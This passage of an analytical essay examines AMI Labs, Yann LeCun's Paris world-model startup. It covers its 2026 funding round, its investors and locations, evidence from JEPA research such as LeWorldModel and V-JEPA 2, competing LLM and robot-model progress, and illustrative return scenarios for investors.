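The figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any startup that would probably fail even if its idea were correct. Palmer's claim about success is more reasonable, although it depends on what AMI succeeds at. We would learn much more from a general-purpose robot that could cope with unfamiliar homes than from a profitable system for running a chemical plant.

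Both approaches could also succeed. LeCun said at VivaTech that LLMs are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding. In Seoul he said that today's AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software. A manufacturer could use a world model to control its machines and an LLM to write its reports. But in an April talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence. If he is right, the LLM companies could have useful products and still lose their investors a great deal of money, whether or not AMI ever sells a product.

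## Was the round Europe's challenge to Silicon Valley?

Palmer treated AMI as a test of which technology the AI industry should build. Some journalists and investors instead saw a Paris company taking on the American firms that dominate AI. Much of AMI's support came from France, but the company also has rich American and Asian backers. Its founders planned it as a global company, and its success might not make Europe much less dependent on American technology.

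### Where the idea came from

Sifted's *Yann LeCun taps European talent for new startup* (2025) reported a speech LeCun gave at the AI-Pulse conference in Paris on 4 December 2025, three months before the round. "Silicon Valley is completely hypnotised by generative models," he said, so researchers had to do work like his elsewhere, "in Paris". His complaint was about intellectual fashion more than nationality. He thought Silicon Valley was too taken with one method to try another, and a lab in New York or Montreal could escape that problem as easily as one in Paris. In the same speech he called his future company a "global entity" with research centres around the world, particularly in Europe, where he thought a lot of talent was wasted for lack of the right environment.

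LeCun made a more political argument to MIT Technology Review. He said that industry and governments wanted a credible AI company that was neither Chinese nor American and worked on the most advanced systems. Many countries want some control over the AI they use. LeCun worried about a future in which AI assistants filter everything people read, and the only choices are closed American systems or open Chinese ones that need adjusting before they will discuss Tiananmen Square. He said people need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a varied press.

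That is a good argument for a European chatbot, but AMI isn't building one, and political topics such as Tiananmen Square don't come up when modeling a jet engine. The argument that fits AMI's plans is that a manufacturer that lets an AI system run its factory depends on the supplier, and has to trust that neither the supplier nor its government will cut off access in a dispute.

When AMI announced the round in March, Pierre-Éric Leibovici, the founder of the French venture firm Daphni, said AMI could be "the first European company to reach the scale of the GAFAM companies", a French term for Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Each of those companies is worth more than $1 trillion, which is more than 220 times AMI's $4.53 billion valuation after the round. Daphni had just invested in AMI, so it would profit if other people believed Leibovici's claim.

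President Emmanuel Macron also claimed the success for France. "This is the France of researchers, builders and the bold," he wrote on X, in a post that AFP quoted. LeCun holds French and American citizenship.

By then LeCun was describing AMI as one of the few frontier labs that were "neither Chinese nor American". The Next Web's *Yann LeCun just raised $1bn* (2026) interpreted this as explicitly positioning AMI as a European, "and specifically French", counter to the American and Chinese giants. Hawley's *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion to Build Machines* (2026) gave the same interpretation in very similar words on the same day, under the subheading "A European Counter to Silicon Valley". LeCun's remark doesn't go that far, because a lab can be neither Chinese nor American without representing Europe. He had also told MIT Technology Review that AMI would be a global company headquartered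 in Paris.

AMI Labs was even more cautious in its launch note, which thanks "global investors" and lists four cities where the company was operating "from day one", but never uses the word "Europe". Denis Barrier of Cathay Innovation tried to present AMI as both European and global, calling it "rooted in Europe but built global from day one".

The Dutch technology site IO+ made the boldest claim of a European challenge. Its *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026) described the round as a "fierce challenge to American dominance" and AMI as a bid for European strategic autonomy, meaning the ability to act without depending on other powers. AMI fit the site's existing coverage, since IO+ already had a series about European substitutes for American platforms, The European Alternative, which it promoted in the middle of the article.

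### How common was the framing?

Most headlines about the round didn't mention a contest between Europe and Silicon Valley. The table below sorts 17 headlines, one from each outlet, all in English or English translation. Each appears once, under its main point.

| Main point of the headline | Headlines |
|---|---|
| Plain report of the company or its funding | 10 |
| A bet against LLMs or the rest of the AI industry | 5 |
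| A European record | 1 |
| Europe against Silicon Valley | 1 |

The ten plain headlines came from Bloomberg, AFP, DT Next's reprint from The New York Times, Tech.eu, SiliconANGLE, VKTR, Improve the News, Slashdot, Global Finance and Singapore's Economic Development Board. The headlines in Fortune, The Next Web, Capacity, Handelsblatt and Reuters set AMI against the rest of the industry, though Reuters was a borderline case because its headline only called AMI's technology "alternative AI". The French Tech Journal's headline was about the European record, and only IO+'s headline set Europe against Silicon Valley.

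This sample is small and not random, and it leaves out the French-language press, where national pride was probably more common. Headlines can also miss a framing that appears later in the article. Hawley's headline for VKTR counts as plain and The Next Web's as a bet against the industry, but both articles presented AMI as Europe's answer to the American giants. Counting those two would raise the total from one to three.

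Still, the sample suggests that the European angle was a secondary theme. LeCun's criticism of LLMs was the more popular story, perhaps because readers could follow it without an interest in European industrial policy. Bloomberg mentioned that AMI was based in Paris but accurately described its leading backers as "global investors".

### Whose money was it?

Global Finance's *Ex-Meta Chief AI Scientist Launches Startup* listed Cathay and the French industrial group Marcel Dassault among AMI's best-known European backers, Nvidia and Bezos Expeditions among the American ones, and Toyota and Samsung among the Asian ones. French Tech Journal's *AMI Labs*, an online directory of the company's investors and staff, lists 71 investors and labels nearly all of them by country or region.

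| Type of investor | Europe | United States | Elsewhere | "Global" or no label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and institutions | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Venture firms | 13 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 22 |
| Individuals | 29 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 38 |
| All | 48 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 71 |

(Cathay, which the directory labels French and global, counts as European here. Toyota Ventures, which it labels American and Japanese, counts under "Elsewhere".)

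About two-thirds of the 71 investors are European, and at least 39 are French. Three of the five firms that led the round are European: Cathay in Paris, HV Capital in Munich, and Hiro Capital in London and Luxembourg. The other two, Greycroft and Bezos Expeditions, are American. All six European companies and institutions are French, including Bpifrance, the public investment bank, and the family holding companies behind the retailers Auchan and Decathlon and the luxury group Kering.

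The number of European investors is a poor guide to how much money they put in. Most are individuals, and some probably invested small sums. One French backer usually puts €100,000 to €200,000 into a startup. If the 29 European individuals had each invested €200,000, they would have supplied €5.8 million, less than 1% of the €890 million round. A few, such as the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, could afford far more, but so could the American investors Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt.

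There is no public figure for the European share of the money. Hiro's €50 million and the €30 million from Seoul's SBVA leave 91% of the round unaccounted for. Even a full list of amounts would not show how much of the money was European, because venture firms mostly invest other people's money. A fund in Paris, for example, may have American pension funds among its investors.

Where the new investors come from also matters less for ownership than the size of the round suggests, because they bought only about 22.7% of AMI. If 60% of their money came from outside Europe, the non-European investors would own about 13.6% of the company. However, an American investor did get a say in how AMI is run, since Greycroft's co-founder Dana Settle joined the board.

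One Hacker News commenter complained that American investors had bought into AMI's first round, as they had with the Paris LLM company Mistral AI, and that Europe was "again missing out". Another asked whether the United States was the one missing out, since the company was in Europe. The first commenter was thinking about who would collect the profits and the second about where the jobs and research would be. Foreign money is a loss for Europe only if European investors would have bought the same shares. AMI originally sought only €500 million, so some of the foreign money may have made the company bigger without displacing European investors.

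### Is AMI really a Paris company?

AMI's headquarters, chief executive Alexandre LeBrun and chief operating officer Laurent Solly are all in Paris. But the French Tech Journal's directory of 16 staff lists five in New York, four in Paris, two in Singapore and one in Montreal. It lists LeCun in both Paris and New York, and gives no location for the other three.

AMI's New York staff include Saining Xie, the chief science officer, and Li Jing, who leads pretraining. While AMI was seeking funding, Smith (2025) presented LeCun's project as a return to his European roots, but LeCun told MIT Technology Review that he would keep his professorship at New York University and continue living in New York, with frequent trips to Paris.

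The directory shows only the early team. According to IO+, AMI planned to grow from about a dozen researchers to 50 within six months, so hiring heavily in one city could change the balance. France's research tax credit, which doesn't apply to researchers in New York, gives AMI a reason to choose Paris. A company can recover roughly 30% of what it spends on eligible research in France, so AMI could get back about €6 million if it spent €20 million. A company with no taxable profit can eventually receive the credit in cash, which makes it more useful than an ordinary tax deduction for a company without revenue.

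Singapore also has a claim on AMI. The headline of an article on the website of its Economic Development Board called the city a "key base". LeCun described Singapore as "a very important location for us", praised its pool of talent and said the investments from Temasek and Sea were important. The board's job is to attract companies to Singapore, so it had as much reason as Macron to emphasize the local connection. The Singaporean state owns Temasek and the French state owns Bpifrance, so both governments have a stake in AMI. Min Lin, the head of AMI's Singapore office, used to work at Sea.

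AMI challenges what most of Silicon Valley believes about AI, but in March it did not threaten any company's sales there. None of the four cities where it works is in California, but its relations with Silicon Valley are friendly. In December LeCun said that Meta would be a partner and that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, "really likes" the project. He later told MIT Technology Review that Meta could be AMI's first customer, because the two were not competing directly. Even IO+, which wrote of a fierce challenge, pointed out that AMI was avoiding direct competition with ChatGPT and Claude.

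### Would European customers prefer it?

AMI's nationality could still help it find customers. Sacra's *AMI Labs non-US non-China AI alternative* argues that European buyers of advanced AI want legal comfort and political independence as well as a good model. An aerospace company, a hospital group or a public agency might more easily approve a supplier from Paris than one from California or Beijing. *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) had also presented AMI as a third path beside those of the United States and China.

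Sacra's evidence is Mistral, which has already sold this kind of independence. Mistral lets customers run its models privately, offers computing power in Europe, and appeals to governments because of its nationality. This shows that some buyers will pay for a European supplier of LLMs, but not that they will pay for a European supplier of world models. A carmaker choosing software to control its robots will care first about whether the robots work.

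Sacra considers AMI's mix of investors an advantage because no single country dominates it. That seems right for a customer who wants to be sure that no government controls AMI. A customer who fears losing access to American technology would instead ask where AMI runs its systems, who operates the servers and who makes the chips. Even if AMI were entirely French, it could still depend on chips from Nvidia, which is also one of its shareholders. IO+ wrote that developing this technology in Europe would reduce the continent's reliance on Silicon Valley, but it would do so only for the part of the system that AMI supplies.

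AMI's promise of openness complicates the case further. LeCun's answer to national dependence is open-source AI, which anyone can adapt to their own language and values. If AMI publishes its research and much of its code, European companies can use them without asking permission, but so can companies in California and Shenzhen. Openness would therefore make Europe more independent without giving it much of a lead.

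### Is it good for Europe if LeCun is wrong?

Jaime Sevilla, who runs the research institute Epoch AI, welcomed a second European lab alongside Mistral. A Hacker News commenter argued that the round was probably good for Europe whatever one thought of LeCun's views. The commenter thought Mistral had fallen behind the best models and was becoming a consultant for European corporations. The commenter considered this a reasonable way to make money, but argued that Europe could not remain competitive if it gave up on frontier research altogether.

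Another commenter replied that LeCun's views could not be set aside so easily. If LLMs were enough, and self-improving AI was less than a year away, AMI was "a distracting boondoggle exactly at the wrong time". Europe would have put its most famous AI researcher and a record sum into the wrong technology just as the right one was taking off.

The reply is correct that the benefit depends partly on the science, but "distracting" implies that the money and people would otherwise have gone to European LLM companies. Much of the money probably would not have. Temasek and Bezos were backing LeCun's alternative, and nothing suggests they would have given Mistral the same sums without AMI. Some investors, such as the venture firm Headline, have shares in both companies. LeCun was unlikely to start an LLM lab, since he left Meta partly because it was concentrating on LLMs.

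The loss of researchers would be more serious, because Europe has fewer people who can train advanced models than it has investors willing to pay them. But AMI's directory lists only four people working full-time in Paris, and even 50 would be a small part of the continent's AI workforce. The round could hardly have made Europe lose the race to build better LLMs. Even with an extra billion dollars, Europe might not have won, because the leading American companies were raising and spending many times as much.

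Europe could also gain from AMI even if JEPA failed, as the history of Meta's laboratory in Paris shows. LeCun pushed Meta to open it in 2015, and Sifted credits it with creating Llama, Meta's LLM, in 2023. Two of Llama's researchers then left to help found Mistral, a European competitor to Meta. If AMI closed in 2030, its former employees might start European companies too, provided enough of them were in Europe and wanted to stay.

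The first commenter has the stronger argument, but only for a modest version of the claim. AMI would probably leave Europe with more trained researchers and published work than it would otherwise have. Whether it could give Europe a company to rival the American giants depends on LeCun being right about world models and on AMI being the company that benefits.

### A billion dollars in Europe and in America

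A third Hacker News commenter thought the excitement showed how little money European startups normally get. The commenter said the press was celebrating $1 billion as the largest seed round in European history, while it was "another Tuesday" in the United States.

The commenter's claim is an exaggeration for a seed round. Oreskovic (2026) noted that only Thinking Machines had raised a larger one anywhere, at $2 billion. But the commenter has a point about AI funding in general. Safe Superintelligence and World Labs had also raised rounds of $1 billion or more before AMI, and established American labs were raising much larger sums. London's Ineffable Intelligence also broke AMI's European record within about two months.

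Another European AI company raised more than AMI that week. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand reported in *La Machine #67* that Nscale, a British company that builds and runs data centres for AI, had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion. That was nearly twice as much as AMI raised, at more than three times AMI's post-money valuation. The round, led by the Norwegian company Aker, was a Series C, a later stage of funding at which investors expect a working business. Nscale already had data centres running in Europe and the United States.

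Nscale is therefore better evidence than AMI that Europe can finance a large AI company, but it is no more independent of Silicon Valley. Nvidia and Dell invested in it, and it planned large projects in Britain with Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Sheryl Sandberg, formerly Meta's second-in-command, was joining its board with Nick Clegg, whose firm Hiro had just helped to lead AMI's round. Both companies had European headquarters and used American money and contacts, but Nscale's business was partly to supply the American AI companies whose approach LeCun rejects.

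The new valuation put Nscale slightly ahead of Mistral, according to O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, so Mistral was still worth about three times as much as AMI. That seems sensible, because Mistral had models, customers and a record of selling to governments, while AMI had a research plan. A French ministry that wanted a European AI supplier in 2026 could choose Mistral but not AMI.

AMI could also become less European if it succeeds. One commenter predicted that American investors would take over and break up any European lab that threatened the big technology companies, or lure away its staff. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, is a milder precedent. It still employs many researchers in London, but its owner is in California. AMI's founders have enough votes to refuse a similar acquisition offer, but they could also accept one, and Bpifrance and the other French shareholders own too little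 of the company to block a sale on their own.

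## Does the research since March 2026 support the bet?

AMI's value to Europe, like its value to investors, depends largely on whether LeCun's technology works. Research since March 2026 supports parts of his case. Small JEPAs have become easier to train and faster at planning, and LeCun and two colleagues have proved that one version can recover the hidden state of a simple, idealised world. But researchers he works with found that changing the background colour of a simulated task made such models fail most of the time. Over the same months, LLM-based systems made mathematical discoveries, which weakens the claim that LLMs are a dead end. Those discoveries are much weaker evidence about robots and factories, where AMI intends to compete and where there is still little public evidence.

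### What does LeCun claim?

LeCun accepts that LLMs are useful, but he told WIRED in March that extending them to human-level intelligence was "complete nonsense". Three weeks later, in a lecture at Brown University, he called the industry's bet on it "complete BS", saying that LLMs are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He said that companies are selling AI agents that take actions, but that almost none of these agents can predict what their actions will do.

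According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told a Paris conference in July that LLMs handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams. But he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

AMI's plan depends on more than this. The company says on its website that generative training has been "astonishingly successful" for language but works badly on data from cameras and other sensors, because much of that data is unpredictable. AMI also has to be right that JEPA is the best alternative.

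Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says researchers don't know what a world model should include, or whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence. Her comments appear in Huxiu's *世界模型* (2026) ("World models"), an article on a Chinese technology site, which also describes a 2024 experiment that helps LeCun's case. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes between two points but did badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests that it had learned typical sequences of turns without learning a reliable map.

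LeCun's timetable is also more cautious than AMI's fundraising might suggest. He said at Brown that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were "on a good path" to human-level intelligence. AMI's money may run out by then, so by his estimate the seed round will probably fund evidence that the idea works rather than a machine with human-level intelligence.

### The case against him

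LeCun's opponents reply that LLMs have changed since he formed his opinion of them. RoboRhythms' *Yann LeCun Raised $1B Saying the AI Industry Got It Wrong*, a blog post, gives the usual arguments: larger models keep gaining surprising abilities, developers now train them on images, video and audio as well as text, and newer models work through problems in explicit steps. It also cites a January 2026 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI of the current kind would do Nobel-level science within two years. Anthropic sells LLMs, so his forecast warrants as much caution as LeCun's.

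Two of these changes bear on LeCun's criticism. The first is training on images. Developers typically use an encoder that turns patches of each image into lists of numbers, which the LLM processes alongside the words. LeCun said at Brown that LLM developers tend to ignore such data, but that is no longer true of the leading companies. The second change is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This rewards the model for being right rather than for matching what somebody wrote, which is what ordinary LLM training rewards.

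Reinforcement learning works best where results are easy to check and mistakes do no harm. A model can try a million versions of a computer program, but a robot that drops a glass may break it. This limitation is LeCun's best reply, because a robot with a good world model could make its mistakes in simulation before acting. But the argument supports world models in general, and a video generator or an ordinary physics simulator could serve the same purpose.

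Some people who know LLMs well share his doubts. Computer scientist Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying LLMs when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

### How a JEPA learns and plans

LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that LeCun and four colleagues released in March 2026, is a good example because its method is unusually simple. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained it on recordings of simulated tasks and the actions taken in them, without telling it what the tasks were or whether an attempt had succeeded. The process has four steps:

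1. The encoder turns each image into an embedding of 192 numbers.
2. The predictor takes that embedding and an action, and estimates the embedding of the next image.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error, plus a penalty that prevents collapse.
4. After training, a planner uses the predictor to compare possible actions with a goal.

The quantity that training reduces is

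‖predicted embedding − actual embedding‖² + 0.1 × collapse penalty

Collapse means the encoder gives every image the same embedding. The penalty, SIGReg, checks whether a batch of embeddings forms a bell curve along each of 1,024 random directions. Identical embeddings would form a single spike instead, so the penalty would be large.

For planning, an engineer supplies a picture of the goal, which the encoder also turns into an embedding. The planner generates many random action sequences, and the predictor estimates the embedding each would lead to. If embeddings had only two numbers and the goal was (3, 1), a plan predicted to end at (2, 1) would have a squared distance of 1 from the goal, and a plan predicted to end at (0, 2) would have a squared distance of 10. The planner keeps the plans with the smallest distances, generates similar ones and repeats the process. The robot carries out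 the first few actions of the best plan, then takes a new picture and plans again, so that prediction errors have less time to build up.

LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model that uses a much larger pretrained image encoder. Its plans cover only short periods, which is a serious limit for robot tasks such as assembling a machine. One way around this is to make each step of the plan a whole skill instead of a small movement. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) applies LeWorldModel's design to this kind of planning.

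### V-JEPA 2 and the box

The best-known test of a JEPA on real robots took place at Meta, before AMI existed. LeCun and Michael Rabbat, now his colleague at AMI, were on the core team. For *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and trained the model to predict the embeddings of the missing patches. To prevent collapse, they used a second copy of the encoder to produce the target embeddings. Its weights were a running average of the first encoder's, and training could not adjust them directly to make the predictions easier.

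That taught the model how scenes change, but not what a robot's actions do. The team therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, along with records of the gripper's movements. They then tried the system on arms of the same type in two laboratories absent from the training data. Each robot had a single low-resolution camera and a picture of the goal.

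The JEPA Wiki lists these success rates, each based on ten trials per laboratory:

| Task | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 80% | 50% | 65% |

It is impressive that the arms could do any of this in an unfamiliar room after so little robot training. But the percentages are rough, since a score of 13 out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The box results also look odd, because the robot did better at placing a box than at grasping one, even though it has to grasp the box first. The trials were few and the conditions varied, so it would be unwise to read much into the difference between any two rows.

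To pick up and place an object, the robot also needed two intermediate pictures from the team, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The task took up to 18 steps, and the model needed about 16 seconds to plan each one, so moving a cup could require almost five minutes of planning. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, contrasts this with about four minutes per step for a planner that generates video. At that speed, the same 18 steps would take 72 minutes. JEPA was therefore much faster than video generation, although neither system was ready for a production line.

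V-JEPA 2 also complicates LeCun's comparison with children. A four-year-old who has been awake 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of visual experience. V-JEPA 2 trained on almost 60 times as much video and still failed to grasp a box in 15 of 20 attempts. Children may do better because they also handle objects or because their brains start with useful structure, but large amounts of video are clearly not enough by themselves.

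AMI needs to know whether much larger models would do better. Assran and colleagues measured how their encoder improved on six tests of recognising objects and movements. Increasing the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million added one percentage point to the average score. A model more than three times as large added 1.5 points, and longer training added another 0.8. Longer and sharper clips brought the total gain to four points, for an average of 88.2%. Scale therefore helped, removing about a quarter of the errors, but the tests measured only recognition, not planning.

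### A proof and a change of colour

In late May 2026, two preprints from LeCun's circle drew attention to how much work remained. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) called them the "first rigorous public signal" of whether the science behind AMI's valuation was making progress. The preprints are useful evidence about LeCun's approach, but they don't show what AMI has done with its money, because the affiliations listed are universities and other research organisations, not AMI.

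The first preprint is mostly mathematics. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) imagine a world with a few hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints, which a camera turns into complicated images. They ask whether LeJEPA, which uses the same collapse penalty as LeWorldModel, can recover the variables from the images.

They prove that it can if the variables follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and change in a simple random way. LeJEPA tries to make the embeddings of successive moments as similar as possible while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian. Suppose a variable's correlation from one moment to the next is 0.9. A linear feature of that variable has the same correlation, but a purely quadratic one has 0.9² = 0.81 and a cubic one 0.9³ = 0.729. Mixing in any nonlinear feature therefore lowers the encoder's correlation,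 to 0.882 if it is 80% linear and 20% quadratic, for example, so the best possible encoder has to represent the variables linearly.

The encoder may still rotate the variables, so that each number in the embedding mixes several of them. Rotation leaves distances unchanged, so it doesn't affect a planner that uses only the distance to a goal. But it is a problem for an engineer who wants to find the one number that represents a joint's angle, perhaps to set a safety limit on it. *DSReg* (2026), an October follow-up, tries to recover the variables individually.

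The larger difficulty is that the guarantee holds only for Gaussian (bell-curve) variables, as Klindt and colleagues prove for the worlds they consider. They also tested the theory on images of a simulated two-joint arm, using R², which is 1 when one set of numbers perfectly predicts another and 0 when it does no better than guessing the average. With Gaussian joint angles, R² reached 0.95. With recordings of an arm trying to reach targets, overall R² never exceeded 0.5, although some individual joint angles were easier to recover.

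This could be a problem for AMI because factories produce the second kind of data. Industrial robots repeat a few purposeful movements, and few managers would let them move at random to meet the theorem's conditions. But the method may still work without the guarantee. LeWorldModel planned well on a similar arm after training on recordings of purposeful movement, and Klindt and colleagues suggest that using information about actions might remove the need for Gaussian variables.

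The second preprint gives AMI's investors more reason to worry. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built a common set of tests for world models. They used Push-T, the simulated block-pushing task, and changed one feature at a time without retraining the models. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. PLDM is an earlier JEPA.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
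|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Block colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Block shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |

(In a separate test with different settings and familiar conditions, LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time.)

A JEPA is supposed to ignore irrelevant details such as the background colour, but nothing in the training data showed the models that this colour could change. In March, LeWorldModel had seemed less sensitive to such details, since its prediction error rose much less when an object suddenly changed colour than when an object jumped to a new place. But the May preprint found that prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed.

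In the same preprint, LeWorldModel succeeded 72% of the time in a simulated task with a robot arm and a cube. A system that imitated expert demonstrations, with no world model, succeeded 84% of the time, and DINO-WM 86%.

These are small models with narrow training, so their failures don't prove that a large one would fail too. DINO-WM, whose encoder was trained on about 124 million varied images, lost a smaller share of its score when colours changed, although that score was much lower to begin with. Maes and colleagues think that better generalisation may require both larger scale and new designs. AMI can afford larger scale, but nobody can say how long new designs would take if it needs them.

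### What has AMI itself published?

Nine months after the round, AMI does not appear to have released a model or a research paper under its own name. According to Slashdot, LeCun had told WIRED that the first models would come quickly but most people would not notice them. In September, Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article.

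AMI scientist Pascale Fung spoke in July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* ("World models are indispensable as AI moves into the real world") reports her view that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative world models. The speed of V-JEPA 2's planning partly supports her view, but a talk is weaker evidence than results from AMI's own systems would be.

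AMI's silence is only weak evidence of trouble, because LeCun can publish academic work through New York University while the company works on something larger. But AMI's next investors will want something they can test.

### What LLM-based systems did in the meantime

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Many researchers had expected a different answer, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

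Progress was also getting faster. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

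These results are strong evidence against the claim that LLM-based systems can only repeat what people have already written. They also weaken part of LeCun's case. Tech Times describes him as arguing that LLMs cannot truly reason or plan, but finding a long proof requires choosing many steps that lead towards a distant result. By October LeCun was making an exception for mathematics and software. That is sensible, but the exception now covers some of the hardest intellectual work people do.

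LeCun could answer that a proof is made of symbols, a computer can often check it, and a wrong step breaks nothing. METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, where success is similarly easy to recognise. A system could be superhuman at such work and still be unable to grip a wet glass with the right force. These results therefore don't refute his claim about physical intelligence, but "dead end" is a poor description of a technology advancing this quickly.

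LeCun could be right that human-level AI needs a new design and still lose to the LLM companies. If their models keep getting better at AI research, they may help invent that design. AMI can buy similar tools, but OpenAI and Anthropic can use their newest models before anyone else.

### The contest that matters is over robots

The main alternative to a JEPA in robotics is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and directly produces movements. Developers usually build these models on LLMs that can process images. AMI's case would be seriously weakened if such models came to work reliably in unfamiliar homes and factories.

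Meta compared V-JEPA 2 directly with one such model, Octo, and with a robot planner based on Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator. All three systems did well at reaching. Meta's was better at handling objects, even though it had learned from about 23,000 robot recordings and Octo was originally trained on more than a million. This is evidence that JEPAs can learn efficiently. But Meta ran the comparison itself, and Octo dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how JEPAs compare with the best robot models of late 2026.

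Video generators have improved too. *OpenWAM*, a Stanford project, adapts an open video generator to robots using 14,640 hours of footage of robots and people handling objects. The generator predicts what the camera should see next, and a second network works out which movements would produce that change. Even if LeCun is right that generative models waste effort on unpredictable details, they can still win if they work well enough and computing power gets cheaper.

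Researchers are also combining the approaches. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes JEPA-VLA, which feeds embeddings from a video JEPA into an existing vision-language-action model, and VLA-JEPA, which adds a world model during training. Meta had already connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM to answer questions about videos. If hybrids like these work best, LeCun will have been right that JEPAs learn something valuable, and the LLM companies will be able to use what they learn.

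A fair test would give a large JEPA and a current vision-language-action model the same robot, similar amounts of compute and rooms absent from both models' training data. Even that test wouldn't cover some of AMI's market, since pushing blocks around a table reveals little about whether a model can predict wear on an aircraft engine.

### What would each outcome be worth?

If vision-language-action models are good enough for most physical work, AMI will lose its main reason to exist as an independent company. Its researchers would still be valuable to a larger company, as World Labs' researchers were to AMD, but the seed investors could easily lose money.

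If JEPAs work well only in narrow settings, AMI could still become a respectable business. Sacra expects it to sell access to models it hosts and versions that customers can run on their own computers. After two more funding rounds that each sold 20% of the company, AMI would have to be worth about $7.1 billion for its seed investors to break even. At a valuation of ten times annual revenue, it would need $710 million in annual sales, equivalent to 710 factories each paying $1 million a year. Tripling the investors' money would require more than 2,100 such customers.

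LeCun could be right about physical tasks and AMI could still earn little. LeWorldModel's code is public, and a student can train the model in an afternoon. Sacra's *Commoditization of Generalized Embodied Control* points out that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has already released the code and weights of π0, a model for controlling robots. Sacra argues that such releases shift profit from companies that build the basic model to companies that have robots at work and learn from their data. It thinks world models have made durable businesses when companies such as Wayve and Waabi tied them to a particular job, such as checking the safety of self-driving vehicles.

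Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that JEPAs beat the alternatives at physical tasks, a 30% chance that AMI then builds the best ones, and a 50% chance that it keeps enough of the profit to become very valuable. The chance of all three is 6%. If AMI is otherwise worth nothing, and it sells a 20% stake in each of two more funding rounds, the seed investors break even on average only if success makes AMI worth about $118 billion.

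A convincing robot demonstration might raise the odds on the science from 40% to 60%, which would lower the required value to $79 billion. If those odds stayed at 40% but AMI were certain to keep the profit from its success, the required value would fall further, to $59 billion. The research published since March provides some evidence about the odds on the science but almost none about the other two odds.
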